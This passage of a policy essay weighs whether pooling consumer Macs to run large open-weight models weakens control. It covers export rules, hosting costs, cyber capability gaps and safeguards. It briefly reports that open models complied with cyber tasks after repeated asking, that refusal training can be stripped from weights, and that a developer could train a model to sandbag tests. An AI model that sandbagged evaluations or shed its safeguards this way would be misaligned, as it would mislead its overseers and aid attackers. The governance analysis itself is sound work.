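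It would also be an expensive way to serve a country. Suppose ten million people each used 10,000 tokens a day. At the 36 tokens a second that Apple measured with Muse Spark Open, they would need about 32,000 clusters of four Mac Studios. The 129,000 machines would cost about $1.4 billion even with 256 GB of memory each. Processing several people's requests together would reduce the number of machines, but the Macs' slow arithmetic limits the reduction.

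A household needs only one cluster and does not need to train a model from scratch, so export controls can hold back a national AI industry without affecting home users. The controls were not meant to stop a few people from running a model on their desks, so their failure to do so is a weak argument against them.

### The rules of 2026

The US loosened its chip controls in 2026 and later tightened them. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has more memory. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers. The recipient must run strict know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

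The Federal Register text also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must list remote users located in China, Russia, Iran or several other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. These conditions add a customer check to an export control, but they apply only to buyers who need a licence.

In May, the Bureau confirmed that companies with headquarters in China need licences for advanced chips even when their subsidiaries operate elsewhere, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). However, the Bureau had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A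 Chinese laboratory could therefore still train a model on chips it could not import by renting them in a foreign data centre.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to obtain a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to investigate their customers' ownership, but it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

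A lot of training is still possible below the limit. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 760 H100s would perform 10^25 FLOP in about five months, enough to reach the EU threshold. Morrison Foerster explain that data centres count together if their owners have networked them to operate as one. A laboratory might still rent from several unconnected data centres that each stay below the limit, though spreading a training run over them would be slower and more expensive.

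Home clusters are far outside the rule's scope. It covers only chips in the advanced categories, which probably exclude the M5 Ultra. Even if regulators counted every Mac at 4,800 TPP, a data centre would need more than 2,500 of them to exceed the limit.

### Future models and published weights

The November rule could still affect home users by slowing the laboratories that train open models. The Bureau of Industry and Security intends the rule to make training advanced models on American chips harder for companies based in China and other countries of concern. Some of those companies publish their models' weights, including Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, one of the models that testers ran on linked Macs.

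It is uncertain how much the rule will slow such companies, since they can still rent American chips below the limit or use Chinese ones. If it delays their next models, home users would wait longer for new releases, but they could still use models that are already available or switch to ones from companies the rule does not restrict, such as Meta.

The same rule removed an export control on model weights. The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights of certain advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Bureau formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, including the classification for weights.

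A government can enforce a restriction on a closed model through its developer, which holds the weights and can refuse a customer or close an account. Meta gave up that power over Muse Spark Open when it published the weights. If the US restricted the model's export now, Meta could take down its download page, but the copies already abroad would keep working.

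## Does pooling make capable open models harder to contain?

The worry about software like Exo is that it could put the largest open-weight models beyond anyone's control. There seems to be no published governance study of Exo itself, but one can reconstruct the argument from work on local and decentralised inference. It has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them.
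2. Without pooling, running the largest models takes hardware that someone else can see or refuse to supply.
3. Pooling removes that need at a price many people can pay.
4. The models can do serious harm.

The point about recall is sound, but the others are only partly right, mainly because commercial services already run the same models for anyone who pays.

### Nobody can recall published weights

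A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the chance to watch for misuse and to fix safeguards as users find holes in them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that these losses are permanent.

Meta requires people to request access or accept terms before they download Muse Spark Open from Hugging Face. The price-comparison page *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) showed 402 downloads within a day of the release. Anyone who downloaded the model could pass the files to others, who would not have to request access or accept terms to get them.

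### Hosted services run the same models for less

The claim about hardware is much weaker. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) named seven platforms that offered the model from the first day, including Together AI and Fireworks AI. A day later, five hosts were charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, the same starting prices Meta lists for its closed Muse Spark model.

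At the 36 tokens a second Apple measured, four Mac Studios generate about 3.1 million tokens a day, which a host would sell for roughly $13. The cheapest four-Mac cluster that can hold the model costs $43,196, enough to buy about 10 billion tokens from a host. The Macs would need nine years to generate that many. They could also use about $4 of electricity a day, at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the owner would save only $9 a day and take 13 years to recover the purchase price.

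The Macs compare better with the host on cost if the model processes far more text than it generates, as software agents often do. Ten input tokens for every output token would add $39 to the host's daily bill at full price, or $5 if the host had already cached the text. Even with the extra $39, the Macs would take more than two years to pay for themselves. They also couldn't generate as much output per day as this estimate assumes, because they would spend part of the day processing input.

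People can also rent the hardware and run the model themselves, since the 4-bit version fits in the 640 GB of memory on a server with eight H100s. Pooling isn't strictly necessary at home either. Storing the weights at 3 bits would shrink them to less than 400 GB, which would fit on a single 512 GB Mac Studio, with some further loss of quality.

Hosts and cloud companies can still keep records and refuse customers, but a customer refused by one host can try another that sells the same model at the same price. Pooling therefore adds little capacity. For the extra money, the owner of pooled devices gets privacy and protection against being cut off, which matter most to someone who has a reason to avoid hosts and can tolerate slow output.

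### Who can afford to run a model privately

Criminal groups as well as small companies can afford a cluster, but Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a reason to think they may get less from it in future. Developers pay for extra training once, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits, whereas users pay for longer reasoning on every task. If most future gains come from longer reasoning, open weights become less valuable to their users and less dangerous.

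Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training, the main stage of training. A hundredfold increase in inference is therefore worth about 25 times as much pre-training, but a home cluster runs that much inference slowly.

AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt to break into a simulated company network. The Macs would take 32 days to generate all 100 million. But much of the total is probably text that the model rereads from a cache, which takes far less work. That would explain why AISI estimated that an attempt would cost only $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open models, at their developers' prices. These prices give an attacker with little money another reason to use a hosted service.

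Better small models weaken Ord's argument. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organisation RAND, reports that the model size needed to reach one fixed benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year, based on results for more than 5,000 open models. Puri cautions that developers may tune models to do well on such tests. Hardware is also improving. Cheema cites research in which the quality of a local model's work per unit of energy rose about fivefold in two years. Higher memory prices have worked against both trends in 2026.

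Ord's conclusion also depends on whether developers use the extra computation during training or after deployment. During training, they can have a model reason at length, keep the best results and train a new model to produce similar answers directly. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program, in a related way. The program searched many moves ahead in games against itself, and its network learned to predict what the search would find. When a developer publishes weights trained like this, everyone who downloads them benefits from the earlier reasoning without having to repeat it. Ord treats this as a separate scenario and expects developers to do some of both.

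### How far open models trail closed ones

The strongest open models are a few months behind the closed frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until a better open model appears. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

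Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison based on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

In cyber capabilities the gap is probably wider than Raschka's figure for Kimi. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. In July, AISI had estimated four to seven months for the best open models it tested, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks. The seven-month figure came from a 32-step attack on a simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours,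 but considers it weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare for what open models may soon be able to do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two closed OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. If open models stay six or seven months behind, one could match that result by about mid-2027. However, AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat the largest recent jumps.

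### What harm they can do

Open models can already help with some serious attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

It is less clear how much damage follows. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that an attacker using the Firefox flaw would still have to get victims to visit a prepared website. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Claude Mythos, a closed model known for its hacking ability, had leaked in April. After a wave of critical software flaws in October, Lambert still largely held to the argument but had become nervous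 about it, and doubted that "fine" described the expensive changes the software industry would have to make.

Other harms do not require a large model. Puri estimated the computation needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfake campaigns, based on the scale of past campaigns and the use of models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. One Nvidia V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, both older chips, could handle much of the estimated range for every type of campaign. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay, would provide more computation than the highest estimates.

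One of Puri's reference cases was a Brexit campaign of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 social media posts. At 50 tokens per post and 36 tokens a second, one computer could write 100,000 posts in less than two days. Puri admits it is not fully proven that models this small are good enough to carry out such campaigns. If they are, one computer is enough to run one. An attacker who wanted more output could run a separate copy of the model on each of several machines, without splitting the model between them.

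Exo-style pooling therefore adds risk only when an attacker needs a very large model, can work slowly and wants to avoid a host's records. A patient search for software flaws might be one example. The attacker could also hide from the host in other ways, such as by renting a server under a false name.

### The case for running models locally

Some people doing legitimate work have the same reasons to avoid hosted services. Cheema describes a friend in cybersecurity who lost access to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT while testing a system's defences to help secure it. This is one anecdote, but security researchers and attackers often make similar requests, so a provider that blocks attackers will sometimes block researchers.

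Governments can also restrict a hosted model. James (2026) reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* that the US imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June after a dispute with Anthropic, its developer, over a way to bypass the model's safeguards. A downloaded model would keep working during such a dispute.

Cheema's broader concern is dependence on a few companies. If only they have the most capable models, Cheema expects them to charge high prices, and sees open models that people can run without a data centre as competition. Not everyone has to own a cluster to benefit, since competing hosts can also keep prices down. Owning the hardware matters more for privacy, because a law firm or hospital could then use a capable model without sending its clients' or patients' records to another company.

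AISI also lists as benefits of open weights that users can adapt the model to their own tasks, no provider can change or retire it, and outside researchers can study its internals. Some research by AISI's Model Transparency team requires access to weights. Most of these benefits are also available on a rented server, so they are a stronger argument for publishing weights than for pooling Macs.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, judged that the benefits of the most capable open models probably outweighed the risks they added, but warned that this could change. Ball also treats whether open models are desirable at the frontier as a separate question from whether they are desirable in general. A government could generally support open models and still want to delay one that is far ahead of existing defences.

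### Tests and duties before release

Developers and governments have the most control before the weights are public. The EU's AI Act exempts general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, though their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open includes commercial terms, so the model may not qualify even if it poses no systemic risk.

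California's SB 53 also applies to open models above its own threshold. Neither law requires a developer to get a licence before publishing weights. A US licensing system would also face a constitutional question, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

Meta evaluated Muse Spark Open under its own safety framework and reported that the model met the thresholds for release, but it published the weights before the full evaluation report. Outsiders can also test a model before its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, appeared about a week before Moonshot planned to publish that model's weights. The assessment gave defenders some warning but did not prevent the release. According to Puri, tests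 also become outdated quickly, and a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them.

### Controls after release

Download sites can remove a model or ask for users' details, and inference hosts can log requests and close accounts. The AI Act and SB 53 do not require download sites to check who their users are, and the proposed US identity checks for cloud customers have not taken effect. Checks at inference hosts could cover most users of the largest models because using a host is much cheaper than owning a cluster. They would miss people willing to pay for their own cluster to keep their use private.

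Safeguards trained into a model's weights are present in every copy. The EU AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks could lead a provider to add them, but the Act largely leaves the choice of method to the provider. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and reports strong results. AISI had less encouraging results with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a cyber task but complied when testers asked a few more times. People with the weights can often remove refusal training altogether, so such safeguards discourage casual misuse at best.

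Hardware rules have little effect on people who already own suitable computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Current US chip controls probably do not cover Macs, and tightening them enough to stop small-scale misuse would affect many other users. In Puri's study, every ordinary business or academic task, such as training a recommendation system, took more computation than any of the harmful campaigns.

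Defence against misuse works wherever an attacker runs the model. The AI Act and SB 53 put duties on developers and leave most of this defence to software makers and network owners. In December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged all organisations to reassess their risks (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). Lee's Firefox result suggests that one practical measure is to shorten the time between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users.

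Puri expects defence to be harder in biology, where using AI to help make a weapon may be much easier than producing and distributing a vaccine. But someone using a model to make a virus would still need a laboratory and the right materials, so Puri recommends that officials identify the materials and data a biological attack would require and restrict access to them.
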